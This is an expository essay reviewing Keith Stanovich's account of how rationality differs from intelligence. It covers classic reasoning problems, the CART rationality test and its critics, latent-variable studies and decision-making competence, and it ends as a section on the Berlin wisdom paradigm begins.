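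A more awkward objection is that Stanovich seems to sort mental functions by which tests measure them. If he assigns whatever IQ tests measure to the algorithmic mind and the rest elsewhere, intelligence and rationality differ by definition. The model is informative only if thinking dispositions help predict errors among people of equal measured intelligence, which researchers can check.

### Two problems

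Together, a bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. What does the ball cost? In Stanovich's model, a person solves the problem like this:

1. The autonomous mind produces the answer "10 cents", because $1.10 splits so easily into a dollar and 10 cents.
2. The reflective mind either lets that answer stand or starts a check.
3. If a check starts, the algorithmic mind holds the answer back and tries it out. A ball at 10 cents means a bat at $1.10 and a total of $1.20, which is too much.
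4. The algorithmic mind then works out a better answer with arithmetic the person has learned. If the ball costs x, then x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, so 2x = 0.10 and x = 0.05.

The ball costs 5 cents. Shane Frederick included the problem in a short test and found that large numbers of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard answered 10 cents (cited in Stanovich and West, 2014, *What intelligence tests miss*). These students could surely do the arithmetic, so the most likely explanation is that they never began to check their answer.

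A correct answer is harder to interpret, because someone who has solved many similar problems may think of 5 cents immediately and have no wrong intuition to override. Stanovich and Toplak (2023) concede in *A good architecture for fast and slow thinking* that older research exaggerated how often people need to override an intuition.

The second problem comes from the computer scientist Hector Levesque. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married, George is not, and we don't know whether Anne is. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? More than 80% of people say they cannot tell, but the answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her.

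People who get this wrong may well have thought about it, but they stop once they notice that a fact is missing and conclude that they don't have enough information. The solution requires working through two cases, Anne married and Anne unmarried, and they finish neither. According to Stanovich's article in Scientific American, most people can reason through both cases if they know they have to, for instance because "cannot be determined" is not among the options. Removing an option doesn't make anyone more intelligent, so people must usually fail largely because they don't see the need to go on. Guessing is also easier with only two answers left, which could account for part of the improvement. People with high IQs are only slightly more likely than others to consider both cases unprompted.

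### Sources of error

Stanovich divides errors into those of processing and those of content. Processing errors arise because people are "cognitive misers", who tend to use the least demanding way of thinking available, even when it is less accurate. He distinguishes three forms of miserliness and two problems of content:

| Source of error | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Default to an automatic response | The person knows how to do better but does not notice the need | Answering "10 cents" |
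| Failed override | The person notices a conflict, but the automatic response wins | Lighting a cigarette after deciding to quit |
| Focal bias | The person thinks deliberately, but about too few possibilities | Stopping at Anne's unknown status |
| Missing mindware | The person never properly learned the rule that the problem requires | Ignoring how rare a disease is |
| Harmful mindware | The person has learned something that leads them astray | Planning investments by horoscope |

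The same wrong answer can have different causes. In the Linda problem, people read about an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned about discrimination and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. The first must be at least as likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Stanovich thinks that most people who choose the second never notice a conflict between their intuition and this logic. The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould noticed it, because he knew the correct answer but kept feeling that Linda couldn't just be a bank teller.

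"Mindware" is the cognitive scientist David Perkins's word for the rules, knowledge and strategies that people retrieve from memory to think well, such as the rules of probability. Suppose a virus infects one person in 1,000, and a test detects every infection but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. People most often say that someone who tests positive has a 95% chance of having the virus. But among 1,000 people, one infected person and about 50 healthy ones will test positive, so the chance is about one in 51, or 2%. Someone who doesn't know that the rarity of the virus matters won't fix the 95% answer by checking it carefully.

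Another example is knowing how to test a hypothesis. Four cards show A, K, 8 and 5, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The right answer is A and 5, because an odd number on the back of the A or a vowel on the back of the 5 would break the rule. About 90% of people get it wrong because they look for cases that fit the rule instead of cases that could refute it. About half choose A and 8, but nothing on the back of the 8 could break the rule.

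Gaps in mindware should be somewhat less common among intelligent people, who tend to get more education. But schools often don't teach these rules, so an intelligent person may never learn them. Stanovich acknowledges that knowledge and processing are also hard to study separately, because someone who has barely learned a rule is less likely to notice when it applies. A wrong answer alone therefore seldom shows whether the person lacked the knowledge or failed to use it.

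Stanovich calls mindware "contaminated" when it consists of ideas that lead people to act against their own interests and that resist criticism. He compares these ideas to genes, which can spread without benefiting the organism that carries them. A belief can likewise spread because it is appealing or impossible to disprove, even if it is false and harms the people who hold it. Learning more won't necessarily help, because the problem is an idea the person has already learned.

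### Dysrationalia and a hard case

Stanovich coined "dysrationalia", modeled on "dyslexia", to mean irrationality despite adequate intelligence. In *Dysrationalia*, Stanovich (1993) proposed it as a new learning disability, partly to make psychologists think harder about how they defined the existing ones. Psychologists diagnosed some learning disabilities from a gap between a child's intelligence and a specific skill such as reading. He argued that a gap between intelligence and rationality could count by the same logic.

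The neurologist Antonio Damasio described patients with damage to part of the frontal lobes whose intelligence was intact but who could no longer manage their lives. The journalist Malcolm Gladwell called such patients perfectly rational people who lack judgment. In *Interview with Keith Stanovich* (Visser, 2009), Stanovich rejected that description because, in his view, nobody who lacks judgment can be rational. He also thinks emotions help rationality more often than not, whereas many laypeople see rational people as unemotional.

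A brilliant physicist can still believe that horoscopes predict illness. *A Taxonomy of Bias* cites a survey of a Canadian club of Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, in which 44% believed in astrology and 56% in extraterrestrial visitors. This suggests that a high IQ gives limited protection against such beliefs, though without a comparison group the survey cannot show that intelligent people are especially prone to them.

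The physicist may merely be ignorant. If everyone she trusts has told her that astrology passed careful tests, and she has had no reason to doubt them, her belief may fit the evidence she has. She is then mistaken but not irrational. If she had never learned why a study needs a control group, however, she would be missing mindware, which Stanovich counts as a source of dysrationalia. He uses the word to describe how well people think, not how much blame they deserve, so it applies even to someone who was never offered the lesson. A physicist, though, has probably been taught why control groups are needed.

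If her astrology group gives her friends and comfort that she values more than being right about the planets, attending its meetings is instrumentally rational. Her belief in astrology is still out of proportion to the evidence. And if she wants to live but refuses treatment because of her horoscope, she is being instrumentally irrational too.

We would need to know how she handles evidence before calling her dysrational. Suppose she remembers the successful predictions, forgets the failures, and can't name any result that would change her mind, although she would never accept such reasoning in physics. That would be epistemic irrationality in someone who is clearly intelligent enough to reason better. But it may be confined to astrology. According to Stanovich, people who are biased toward their own side on one topic are not necessarily biased on another, so it is safer to call her irrational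 about astrology than irrational in general.

A belief's strangeness is not enough to show that it is irrational. The rational thinking test that Stanovich and his colleagues developed treated zero belief in conspiracies as ideal. In *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, he says that he and Toplak now see many defects in this approach, because real conspiracies are common enough to make some suspicion reasonable. *Individual differences in reasoning* (2000) discusses similar doubts about whether laboratory errors show irrationality. A wrong answer may come from a lapse of attention or from a limit on what anyone could compute, or the researchers may be applying the wrong standard.

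### Narrow and broad concepts of intelligence

Stanovich needs a narrow concept of intelligence, limited to what the tests measure, because under a broad concept such as Baron's, dysrationalia would be a lack of intelligence. In *How to Think Rationally about World Problems*, Stanovich (2018) points out that many theoretical definitions of intelligence mention judgment or adaptation to circumstances, but common intelligence tests assess neither. Anyone who combines such a definition with an IQ test credits high scorers with judgment the test did not assess. Even specialists use both the broad and the narrow concept. Burgoyne and colleagues (2021) call rationality "a hallmark of intelligent behavior" in their study *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*.

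Stanovich also worries about the prestige of the word "intelligence". Sternberg and the psychologist Howard Gardner have tried to correct the emphasis on IQ by recognizing practical, creative, interpersonal and other intelligences. Stanovich thinks this backfires because, after a century of testing, people associate "intelligence" mainly with IQ, so the more qualities the word covers, the more important IQ appears. He titled a section of *Rationality and the Reflective Mind* (2011) "Intelligence Imperialism". He would rather give the other qualities their own names.

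Stanovich supports the separation with a thought experiment from Baron, in which everyone in North America takes a harmless pill one night and wakes up with room for one more item in working memory. Baron and Stanovich both expect that little would change. People would still choose ineffective treatments and make poor investments, but they would do it faster. This is plausible for the next morning but less plausible over twenty years, because people with better memories might learn more statistics and so acquire more mindware. The thought experiment also doesn't favor a narrow definition of intelligence over a broad one. Baron, who prefers a broad definition, can conclude that the pill would improve only a part of intelligence, while Stanovich can conclude that it would improve intelligence but not rationality.

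Sternberg and others who prefer a broad concept of intelligence can reply that Stanovich defines it by what the tests measure, even though the concept is older than the tests and the people who built them had a broad one in mind. Alfred Binet, who devised the first practical intelligence test, considered judgment the core of intelligence, and Wechsler's definition included rational thinking. If their tests failed to capture judgment, the remedy would be to improve the tests rather than narrow the concept. In his theory of "successful intelligence", Sternberg adds creative and practical abilities to analytical ones and evaluates them by how well they help people reach their goals in their own circumstances. His surveys found that laypeople also understand intelligence broadly. Stanovich himself granted in 1993 that the everyday concept is broad and that the tests capture only a small part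 of the mind.

Average IQ scores have risen by about 30 points in a century, and in 2018 Sternberg asked why so many grave problems remain. He concluded that solving them takes more than the abilities IQ tests measure. Stanovich agreed, though he noted that poverty and violence had declined. He called much of what is missing rationality rather than another kind of intelligence.

The two sides could agree on every fact about our physicist and still disagree about whether to call her highly intelligent. The narrow concept is more useful for studying how closely intelligence and rationality are related, but if we use it, a weak correlation between rationality and IQ shows little about intelligence as most people understand it.

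### Thin and broad rationality

Rationality also has narrower and wider versions, which the social theorist Jon Elster distinguished as thin and broad. Mongin (1991) explains in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy* that Elster's thin theory is the one economists traditionally use, in which a person has a set of feasible options and preferences among them. The broad theory also requires the person's beliefs and preferences to be rational themselves. Later writers drew the line differently. *A Plea for Broad Rationality* (2016), which summarizes a book by Stanovich and his colleagues, counts both instrumental and epistemic rationality as thin, so broad rationality adds only the evaluation of goals.

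The same summary gives the example of a politician who wants to replace democracy with a dictatorship and wins support by spreading fear. If spreading fear works, the politician is rational in the thin sense. Anyone who finds this inadequate needs a way to criticize the goal, preferably one that doesn't just favor their own goals.

Stanovich's proposal is to start from people's preferences about their own preferences. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for a being that acts on its desires without caring which desires it has. Most people do care. One of Stanovich's examples is John, a smoker who wishes he didn't want to smoke. If S stands for smoking, N for not smoking, and ≻ for "is preferred to", John's attitudes are as follows:

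- First-order preference: S ≻ N
- Second-order preference: (N ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ N)

John wants to smoke but wishes he preferred not to. If he reflects on these two attitudes and endorses the second, he has a third-order preference, [(N ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ N)] ≻ [S ≻ N], and more reason to join a program for quitting or stay out of smoky bars. Stanovich calls the aim of this process rational integration, meaning agreement among the levels of preference. The process requires decoupling, because John has to consider a desire he does not have as one he could have.

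This method allows people to criticize a goal without borrowing anyone else's values, but it guarantees only that their preferences agree with one another. A politician who wants power and is glad to want it would pass the test. The higher-order preference is also not always the better one. A member of a cult may wish to be rid of a lingering desire to see her family, even though that desire is healthier than the wish to lose it. Stanovich acknowledges this problem in a passage quoted in *Stanovich on CEV*, where he compares self-criticism to repairing a boat at sea. The sailor has to stand on some planks while replacing others, and may be standing on a rotten one. Harmful mindware can affect higher-order preferences as easily as any others.

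Most of Stanovich's theory concerns how people pursue goals rather than which goals they should have. The algorithmic mind can simulate ways to reach any goal, and mindware such as probability theory improves plans for any goal. Even the thinking dispositions of the reflective mind mostly affect how people form beliefs and pursue their goals. A would-be dictator, for example, can gather information patiently, listen to critics and think years ahead. The autonomous mind has built-in goals, such as avoiding pain, but cannot examine them. The theory addresses the choice of goals only when people use the reflective mind to criticize their own desires.

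Stanovich does not always include the choice of goals in his definition of rationality. He told Visser that being rational involves "adopting appropriate goals", but the definition he published with West in 2014 covers only instrumental and epistemic rationality. The test he and his colleagues built mainly measures rationality in this thin sense, so a high score does not show that a person's goals are worth pursuing.

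He also doubts that greater rationality would settle conflicts between people with different values. Trade and immigration, for instance, may reduce inequality worldwide while increasing it within the United States. Two well-informed people can disagree about which effect matters more without either making an error that his test would detect. Stanovich notes that philosophers have studied how to judge rationally between conflicting values, but he thinks their work cannot yet answer questions on this scale.

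## How far rationality and intelligence come apart in tests

If Stanovich's theory is right, intelligence should protect people from errors much better when it is obvious that a problem needs careful thought than when nothing prompts them to doubt their first reaction. Researchers have tested this by giving the same people ability tests and tasks from the "heuristics and biases" tradition, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky founded in the early 1970s. A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and a bias is a systematic error, often caused by such a shortcut.

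### The tasks and their scoring

One standard task, the Linda problem, tests for the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Another, the four-card problem, is known as the Wason selection task, after the psychologist Peter Wason. The virus problem tests for base-rate neglect, as does a similar problem that relies on stereotypes. People learn that a sample contains 996 women and 4 men, then read a description of a randomly chosen member who sounds like a man. The usual scoring counts "woman" as correct.

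In a framing task, people judge the same facts described in two ways. A doctor might say that 90 of 100 patients survive an operation, or that 10 of 100 die. Someone who rates the operation 6 out of 7 after the first description and 4 after the second has a framing effect of 2 points. The effect is zero for someone who gives the same rating both times.

Overconfidence tests measure how well people judge their own knowledge, not how much they know. Researchers ask factual questions and have people state how sure they are of each answer. The score is average confidence minus the percentage of correct answers. If Maria answers 13 of 20 questions correctly (65%) and is 85% confident on average, she is overconfident by 20 points. If Tom gets only 8 right (40%) but his average confidence is also 40%, he gets a perfect score of zero.

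Myside bias is the tendency to evaluate evidence in a way that favors one's own opinions or side. In one experiment, American participants read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and 78% wanted the United States to ban it. Others read the same statistic about the Ford Explorer, an American car, and only 51% thought Germany should ban it. The statistic was true of the Explorer. Some of the gap may be defensible, since people may feel they have less say in what another country bans.

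The car experiment used a between-subjects design, in which each person sees only one version. Participants can't guess the purpose by comparing versions, but researchers can't score individuals. They can only check whether the gap between the groups is smaller among more intelligent people. In a within-subject design, everyone sees both versions, so researchers can score each person, but participants may notice the inconsistency being tested.

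### Biases that intelligence hardly reduces

In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, Stanovich and West (2008) found across seven studies that many biases had no correlation with cognitive ability. These included the conjunction fallacy, framing effects, base-rate neglect and anchoring, in which people's estimates shift toward a number they have just seen. People with higher ability were less likely to make some other errors, such as preferring a bowl with 8 winning balls out of 100 to one with 1 out of 10 because 8 is more than 1.

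Myside bias has given the most consistent results. In the car experiment, participants in the upper half for cognitive ability showed as much of it as those in the lower half. In another study, Stanovich's group examined 15 questions on which people's views tended to suit their own circumstances. Smokers, for instance, were less likely to accept that secondhand smoke is harmful. The bias was no smaller in the more able half on any of the 15 questions. In the 1980s, the psychologist David Perkins had similarly noticed that more intelligent people produced more arguments about an issue, but hardly more arguments against their own position.

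Most of these participants were university students, but range restriction can't fully explain the results, because it normally shrinks a real correlation rather than eliminating it, and several of these correlations were zero. However, a median split discards information, so a weak relation could have gone unnoticed.

Whether intelligence helps on these tasks seems to depend largely on the instructions. In logic problems like the one about cigarettes and addictive things, more intelligent people do better when researchers tell them to assume that the premises are true and judge only whether the conclusion follows. The myside tasks give no comparable instruction, and intelligence hardly helps with them, as Stanovich's theory predicts.

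The bias blind spot is the tendency to see other people's biases more readily than one's own. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich found in 2012 that more able students had, if anything, a slightly larger blind spot. Being less biased did not explain this, since performance on the bias tasks was generally unrelated to either ability or the size of the blind spot. In Big Think's *Why do smart people do dumb things?*, Stanovich calls ability "no inoculation at all" against the blind spot, at least within the limited range of a university sample.

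A New Yorker article presented the 2012 study as evidence that intelligent people are more prone to biases in general. A commenter in the forum discussion *the new yorker article on cognitive biases* points out that West and his colleagues wrote nearly the opposite. They described the blind spot as an exception, because most biases weaken as cognitive ability rises.

### A comprehensive test of rational thinking

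Separate experiments can't show how rational a person is overall. Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak therefore combined many tasks in the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART), which they published in their 2016 book *The Rationality Quotient*. Its 20 subtests cover topics including probability, scientific reasoning, framing, overconfidence and financial knowledge. Four of them measure contaminated mindware, such as superstition and belief in conspiracies. Four questionnaires about thinking dispositions accompany the subtests but don't count toward the total score.

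Each subtest contributes a set number of points to the overall score. Scattered Thoughts' *notes on the rationality quotient toward a test of rational thinking* (2017), a reader's summary of the book, describes the scoring of probability questions as generous, with credit for answers of roughly the right size or in the right direction. The full test takes up to three hours. The researchers gave it to 350 paid volunteers in a laboratory and 397 online workers.

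Subtests differ greatly in how closely they go with intelligence. Stanovich gave these correlations in an interview with Hale (2016), in *Rationality Quotient*:

| What the subtest measures | Correlation with intelligence | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic reasoning, scientific reasoning, resisting intuitive wrong answers, financial literacy | about .50 or higher | 25% or more |
| Overconfidence | .38 | 14% |
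| Myside bias | .38 | 14% |
| Belief in conspiracies | .34 | 12% |
| Framing | .28 | 8% |
| Judging expected value | .21 | 4% |
| Waiting for a larger sum of money | .06 | under 1% |

Some of the low correlations partly reflect unreliable measurement. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* (Berthet and de Gardelle, 2023) reviews 108 studies with 58,808 participants and lists the reliability of many such tasks. For the CART, it lists reliabilities of .55 for overconfidence, .66 for framing and .97 for choices between sooner and later money. If the intelligence measure has a reliability of .90, correcting for unreliability with Spearman's formula raises the correlation with intelligence from .38 to .54 for overconfidence and from .28 to .36 for framing. The correlation for choices between sooner and later money stays at .06.

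Patience with money is therefore the measure in the table most clearly separate from intelligence, but it may not be a measure of rationality. Someone who takes $50 today instead of $60 next month may have rent to pay, so it is debatable whether a thin conception of rationality should count impatience as an error.

The .38 for myside bias is also hard to reconcile with the earlier findings of almost no relation. In the CART, people rate arguments and are scored on how closely their ratings follow their prior opinions, which is a different task from the car experiment. The samples differed too, since the online workers and volunteers probably varied more in ability than students do. Either difference could explain the higher figure, which suggests that myside bias may be independent of intelligence only for particular tasks and samples.

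### Ritchie's criticism

The total score correlated at .695 with a short ability test made up of analogies, antonyms and a word checklist. Ritchie (2017), in *Review of: The Rationality Quotient*, thought this figure undermined the book's claim that standard IQ tests ignore rationality. He wrote at one point that the tests share over two thirds of their variance, but the correct figure is 48% (.695 squared). His argument doesn't depend on this error, and he expected that a fuller intelligence test and using latent variables would increase the overlap further.

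That expectation is reasonable. If the reliability were .90 for the CART total and .80 for the short ability test, the corrected correlation would be .82, which is in the range where researchers disagree about whether two measures are distinct. If both reliabilities were .90, the corrected correlation would be .77. Even the uncorrected correlation of .695 implies that fewer than 3% of people with an IQ of 130 would score below average on rationality.

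The researchers also gave a short form of the CART to 372 university students, and scores correlated with ability at only .50. This is weak evidence against Ritchie. Scores on the short and full forms correlate at .97, so the choice of subtests probably doesn't explain the lower correlation. For ability, the researchers used the students' self-reported scores on the SAT, an American college admission test. If the spread in ability among these students was about 60% of that in the full-form sample, range restriction alone would reduce the correlation from .695 to .50.

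Ritchie also wanted evidence of incremental validity, meaning that a new test predicts something important that existing tests do not. Without it, he argued, the CART risks the jangle fallacy of giving a new name to an old quality. The book's preface says its authors were not concerned with this question, which Ritchie found baffling.

The authors had answered parts of this criticism before he published it. Stanovich told Hale that they wanted to measure rational thinking because it matters in its own right, not to build a better intelligence test or improve on the predictions of existing ones. The book adds that they would be happy if the CART turned out to measure only intelligence, since its questions are more obviously useful than questions about obscure vocabulary. It also compares rationality with reading comprehension, which correlates with IQ at .6 to .7. But psychologists still find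 it useful to speak of dyslexia when an intelligent child reads poorly.

The dyslexia comparison does show that two qualities can correlate highly and still differ in some people in ways worth knowing about. And a university that wants to find out whether its students have learned to reason about probability should test that directly, even if an IQ test would predict the results. But neither point supports the stronger claim that intelligence tests miss rationality, and Ritchie's demand is fair when applied to that claim.

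In 2018, after the review, Stanovich still argued that the correlation leaves "plenty of room for dissociations". He pointed to highly educated professionals who make the errors the CART measures, such as doctors who showed framing effects in medical decisions and lawyers who were more willing to settle a case when the settlement was presented as a gain. These examples show that intelligence does not prevent such errors, but researchers would have to compare the professionals with less intelligent people facing the same decisions to find out whether it reduces them much.

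### Correlating rationality and intelligence as latent variables

Burgoyne and colleagues did the kind of analysis Ritchie had asked for, although they collected their data before the CART appeared. They recruited 352 people aged 18 to 35 from the Georgia Institute of Technology and elsewhere in Atlanta, and analyzed data from 331 of them. About half had never attended college, so range restriction was less of a problem than in most earlier studies.

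Participants took ten ability tests. Three measured fluid intelligence, with tasks such as completing a pattern or continuing a series of numbers. Three measured working memory, and four measured attention control, the ability to keep one's thoughts and actions on a goal despite distraction. In one attention task, an asterisk flashes on one side of the screen and people have to look immediately at the other side, where a letter appears for a tenth of a second.

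The rationality tests were ten Wason selection problems, seven conjunction problems and two kinds of base-rate problem. People averaged only 0.74 out of 10 on the selection problems and 2.3 out of 7 on the conjunction problems. On base-rate problems where a stereotype conflicted with the base rate, they answered only 37% correctly.

#### The task that went the wrong way

On the diagnostic base-rate problems, which resemble the virus problem, people who did well on the other tests gave answers further from the correct one. The scoring used the distance between the two. In one problem, 1% of people have skin cancer, and a test detects 99.5% of cases and gives a false alarm for 0.5% of healthy people. The chance that someone with a positive result has cancer is then:

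(0.01 × 0.995) / (0.01 × 0.995 + 0.99 × 0.005) ≈ 0.67

A person who ignores the base rate and answers 99.5% is therefore off by 32.5 points.

The reversal could mean that the tasks don't measure a common ability, since people who seemed more rational on three of them seemed less rational on the fourth. It could also come from badly written questions, because some left out the false-alarm rate and the skin cancer problem described it confusingly. A later study, *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias* (2023), favors the second explanation. It found that people who were better at resisting intuitive answers made smaller errors on base-rate problems, though their errors were more consistently in one direction. Burgoyne and colleagues left the diagnostic problems out of their main analysis because including them would have made the rationality factor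 hard to interpret.

#### The correlation of .54

They estimated a latent variable for rationality from the remaining three tasks. It accounted for 74% of the variance in the conjunction problems, 33% in the stereotype problems and only 11% in the selection task, so it mainly represents reasoning about probability. The variable correlated with general intelligence at .54, so the two share 29% of their variance. A model that treated them as a single quality fitted the data much worse. At that correlation, about one in ten people with an IQ of 130 would be below average in rationality.

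When Burgoyne and colleagues removed the part of each score that depended on general intelligence, the three tasks still formed a factor of their own. This counts against the idea that rationality tests correlate only because they all require intelligence. But the conjunction and stereotype problems both ask people to choose between two statements after reading a description designed to mislead them, and familiarity with that kind of trick could also produce a common factor. Burgoyne and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they recommend using more varied formats.

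The "correct" answers can also be disputed. One stereotype problem describes Kurt, who works long hours on Wall Street and wears Armani suits, and asks whether he lives in a condo or a farmhouse. Farmhouse residents outnumber condo residents in the sample by about 332 to 1, so "farmhouse" earns the point. But if the description is 300 times as likely to fit a condo resident as a farmhouse resident, the odds favor "farmhouse" by only 332 to 300. Someone who weighed the evidence properly could easily choose "condo" and lose the point.

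#### The role of attention

Rationality correlated at .56 with fluid intelligence, .49 with attention control and .44 with working memory. With attention control held constant, the correlation with fluid intelligence fell to .32 and the correlation with working memory fell to .10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. People with good working memory seem to do better on rationality problems mainly because they control their attention better, which would make sense if the main difficulty is resisting a tempting answer. Fluid intelligence apparently contributes something beyond attention control, perhaps the ability to think of alternatives.

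This part of the study is less secure than the .54. Attention control and fluid intelligence initially correlated at .93, too high to separate them statistically. Burgoyne and colleagues had to drop one attention task to lower the correlation to .83, and a different choice of tasks might have changed the result.

Ritchie had expected latent variables to increase the overlap, but the correlation of .54 is lower than the CART's .695. The two studies measured different things, though. The CART includes subtests on financial and statistical knowledge, and the ability test given with it was mostly verbal, so scores on both depend heavily on what people have learned. Burgoyne and colleagues used pattern, memory and attention tasks and tested only a small part of rationality. A study that gave the full CART alongside a full intelligence test could resolve the difference.

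### One ability or several

A correlation between intelligence and "rationality" is easiest to interpret if rationality is one thing. Nearly all ability tests correlate with one another, but bias tasks often don't. In the Atlanta study, the average correlation among the four rationality tasks was only .24.

Berthet and de Gardelle report that some researchers have found a single factor, but that several analyses support more than one. Predrag Teovanović, Goran Knežević and Lazar Stankov presented their 2015 analysis as evidence against a one-factor theory of rationality. For the seven biases that Berthet and de Gardelle list from this study, the reliabilities range from .66 to .94, which is high enough that a strong common factor would have produced correlations between the tasks.

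The choice of tasks also affects the outcome. When Berthet and two colleagues (2022) added four reliable bias tasks to six tasks widely used to measure decision-making competence, the evidence for a general competence disappeared. Nikola Erceg, Zvonimir Galić and Andreja Bubić (2022) did find a weak rationality factor, but numeracy and actively open-minded thinking explained most of it. *The persistence of cognitive biases in financial decisions across economic groups* (2023) reports that ten biases were largely unrelated among 3,346 people. That study recorded each bias only as present or absent, which tends to lower correlations, so it is weaker evidence than its sample size suggests.

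A factor common to bias tasks may reflect intelligence plus caution rather than rationality. In *Cognitive Abilities, Monitoring Confidence, and Control Thresholds Explain Individual Differences*, Jackson, Kleitman and colleagues (2016) gave 250 people seven bias tasks. Those who did well tended to reason better, feel less confident in their answers and need more certainty before acting on them. According to Burgoyne and colleagues, these three traits fully accounted for the correlations among the tasks.

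Stanovich and his co-authors don't expect rationality to have a general factor like g. They argue that teaching someone to use base rates should not make that person more patient with money. On this view, the total CART score is like a student's grade average, which can be useful even if history and chemistry require different talents. In the CART data, though, scores on probability and scientific reasoning together correlated at .79 with scores on the rest of the test. Intelligence probably contributes to that correlation, but the skills are more closely related than the theory requires.

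Many subtests of the CART may not measure a single quality. *Psychometric properties of the short-form CART* (Tillema, Bouwmeester and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of 185 Dutch engineering students who took a translation of the short form. The researchers checked whether the questions in each of its twelve subtests measured one quality. All the questions did in two subtests, only some did in three, and no group of questions did in the other seven. Many students skipped questions, and the researchers counted most skipped reasoning questions as wrong, which may have distorted the results. Still, a low correlation between intelligence and a subtest is hard to interpret if the subtest measures a mixture of qualities.

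### Thinking dispositions

If rationality is partly separate from intelligence because it depends on a willingness to think, measures of that willingness should be fairly independent of ability and should help predict errors. Good evidence supports the first prediction. *The Relationship of Need for Cognition and Typical Intellectual Engagement with Intelligence* (Schweitzer, Lindenberg and colleagues, 2025) combined many studies of how much people enjoy and seek out demanding thought. This trait correlated at .18 with fluid intelligence (in more than 25,000 people), .26 with crystallized intelligence and .23 with general intelligence. Some of the independence may arise because the studies measured the trait with questionnaires and intelligence with ability tests.

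It is less clear how much dispositions help predict errors. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which dispositions explained only 3% of the variance in rational thinking beyond what SAT scores explained. But in the CART data, a questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking predicted the total score better than SAT scores did. It is surprising that people's descriptions of their own open-mindedness would predict how well they solve probability problems. The questionnaire may partly measure education or studiousness, a possibility Scattered Thoughts raises.

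A test of behavior would avoid that doubt. The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of problems like the bat and ball. Toplak, West and Stanovich found in *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks* (2011) that it predicted performance on other bias tasks well even after they controlled for cognitive ability. They interpret it as a measure of miserly thinking. But the test also requires ability. Earlier studies found correlations of .40 to .45 with measures of cognitive ability, and *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* (2026) found a correlation of .62 with a general intelligence test. The more the reflection test depends on intelligence, the more of its predictive power could come from intelligence that the other ability measures missed.

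### Decision-making competence and life outcomes

A different test partly meets Ritchie's demand for incremental validity. In 2007 Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff published a measure of adult decision-making competence. Its six tasks cover framing, overconfidence, sunk costs (persisting with something because of what one has already spent on it), knowledge of social norms, consistent judgments of risk, and the correct use of rules for choosing among options. Total scores correlated at .61 with a pattern-completion test of fluid intelligence and .50 with reading comprehension, an overlap with intelligence similar to that in the other studies.

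The three researchers also used a questionnaire, the Decision Outcomes Inventory, to ask participants which bad outcomes they had experienced, from returning a rented movie unwatched to going bankrupt. People with higher decision-making competence reported fewer bad outcomes, even after the researchers controlled for fluid intelligence. This is the most direct evidence that tests of rational thinking measure something of practical importance that intelligence tests do not.

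This finding has two weaknesses. Intelligence tests measure intelligence imperfectly, so controlling for test scores leaves some differences in intelligence uncontrolled, and the effects of those differences can be mistaken for effects of decision-making competence. The finding has also not held up consistently. Berthet and de Gardelle report that Erceg and his colleagues found no evidence that performance on bias tasks predicted inventory scores, job and career satisfaction, or peer ratings of the quality of people's decisions. The personality traits conscientiousness and emotional stability best predicted inventory scores. Berthet and de Gardelle mention similar unpublished results of their own, but warn that these studies used relatively few bias tasks.

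### How much of rationality is separate

In the Atlanta study, about 70% of the variance in rationality was unrelated to general intelligence. For the CART the figure is about half, or perhaps only a third after correction for measurement error. By the usual conventions, even the CART figure is probably high enough to treat rationality and intelligence as distinct, but they overlap more than the phrase "what intelligence tests miss" suggests. People who score very high on intelligence tests usually reason more rationally than average, and exceptions range from uncommon to rare. Intelligence is much less predictive of specific habits, such as being fair to the other side of an argument.

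The part of rationality scores that intelligence doesn't explain probably reflects several qualities, including training in probability and science, caution about first impressions, and open-mindedness. A person can have one of these without the others. So a low rationality score doesn't show why someone did badly, and two equally intelligent people with the same total may make quite different mistakes.

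These estimates also come from tests, which may not capture how people usually think. Scattered Thoughts points out that anyone who has studied statistics will recognize what most CART questions are testing, but may still fail to apply the same rule in daily life. Berthet and de Gardelle quote Kahneman's remark that "much of life resembles a between-subjects experiment", because people usually meet a decision in only one version. Intelligence protected people least from bias in between-subjects experiments. Berthet and de Gardelle note that biases are not always smaller when people see both versions, so the difference between the designs may matter less than Kahneman assumed. If he was right, though, intelligence and rationality are less closely related in everyday life than the CART indicates.

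## Wisdom as expert knowledge about life: the Berlin paradigm

Tests of rational thinking mostly take people's goals as given. A test of wisdom has to cover judgment about goals as well, and it has to use problems with no single right answer. In the mid-1980s, the psychologist Paul Baltes and his colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin began to develop such a test. Their approach, the Berlin wisdom paradigm, is a performance measure, meaning that raters score people's answers to difficult life problems.

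### Wisdom as a kind of expertise

*Manual for the Assessment of Wisdom-Related Knowledge* (Staudinger, Smith and Baltes, 1994) treats good judgment and advice about life as a form of expertise. Psychologists had already studied experts in fields such as chess and physics, who know many facts about their subject (factual knowledge) and many ways of dealing with its problems (procedural knowledge). A chess expert, for example, knows many openings and how to attack a badly defended king. The Berlin group assumed that a wise person has both kinds of knowledge about life.

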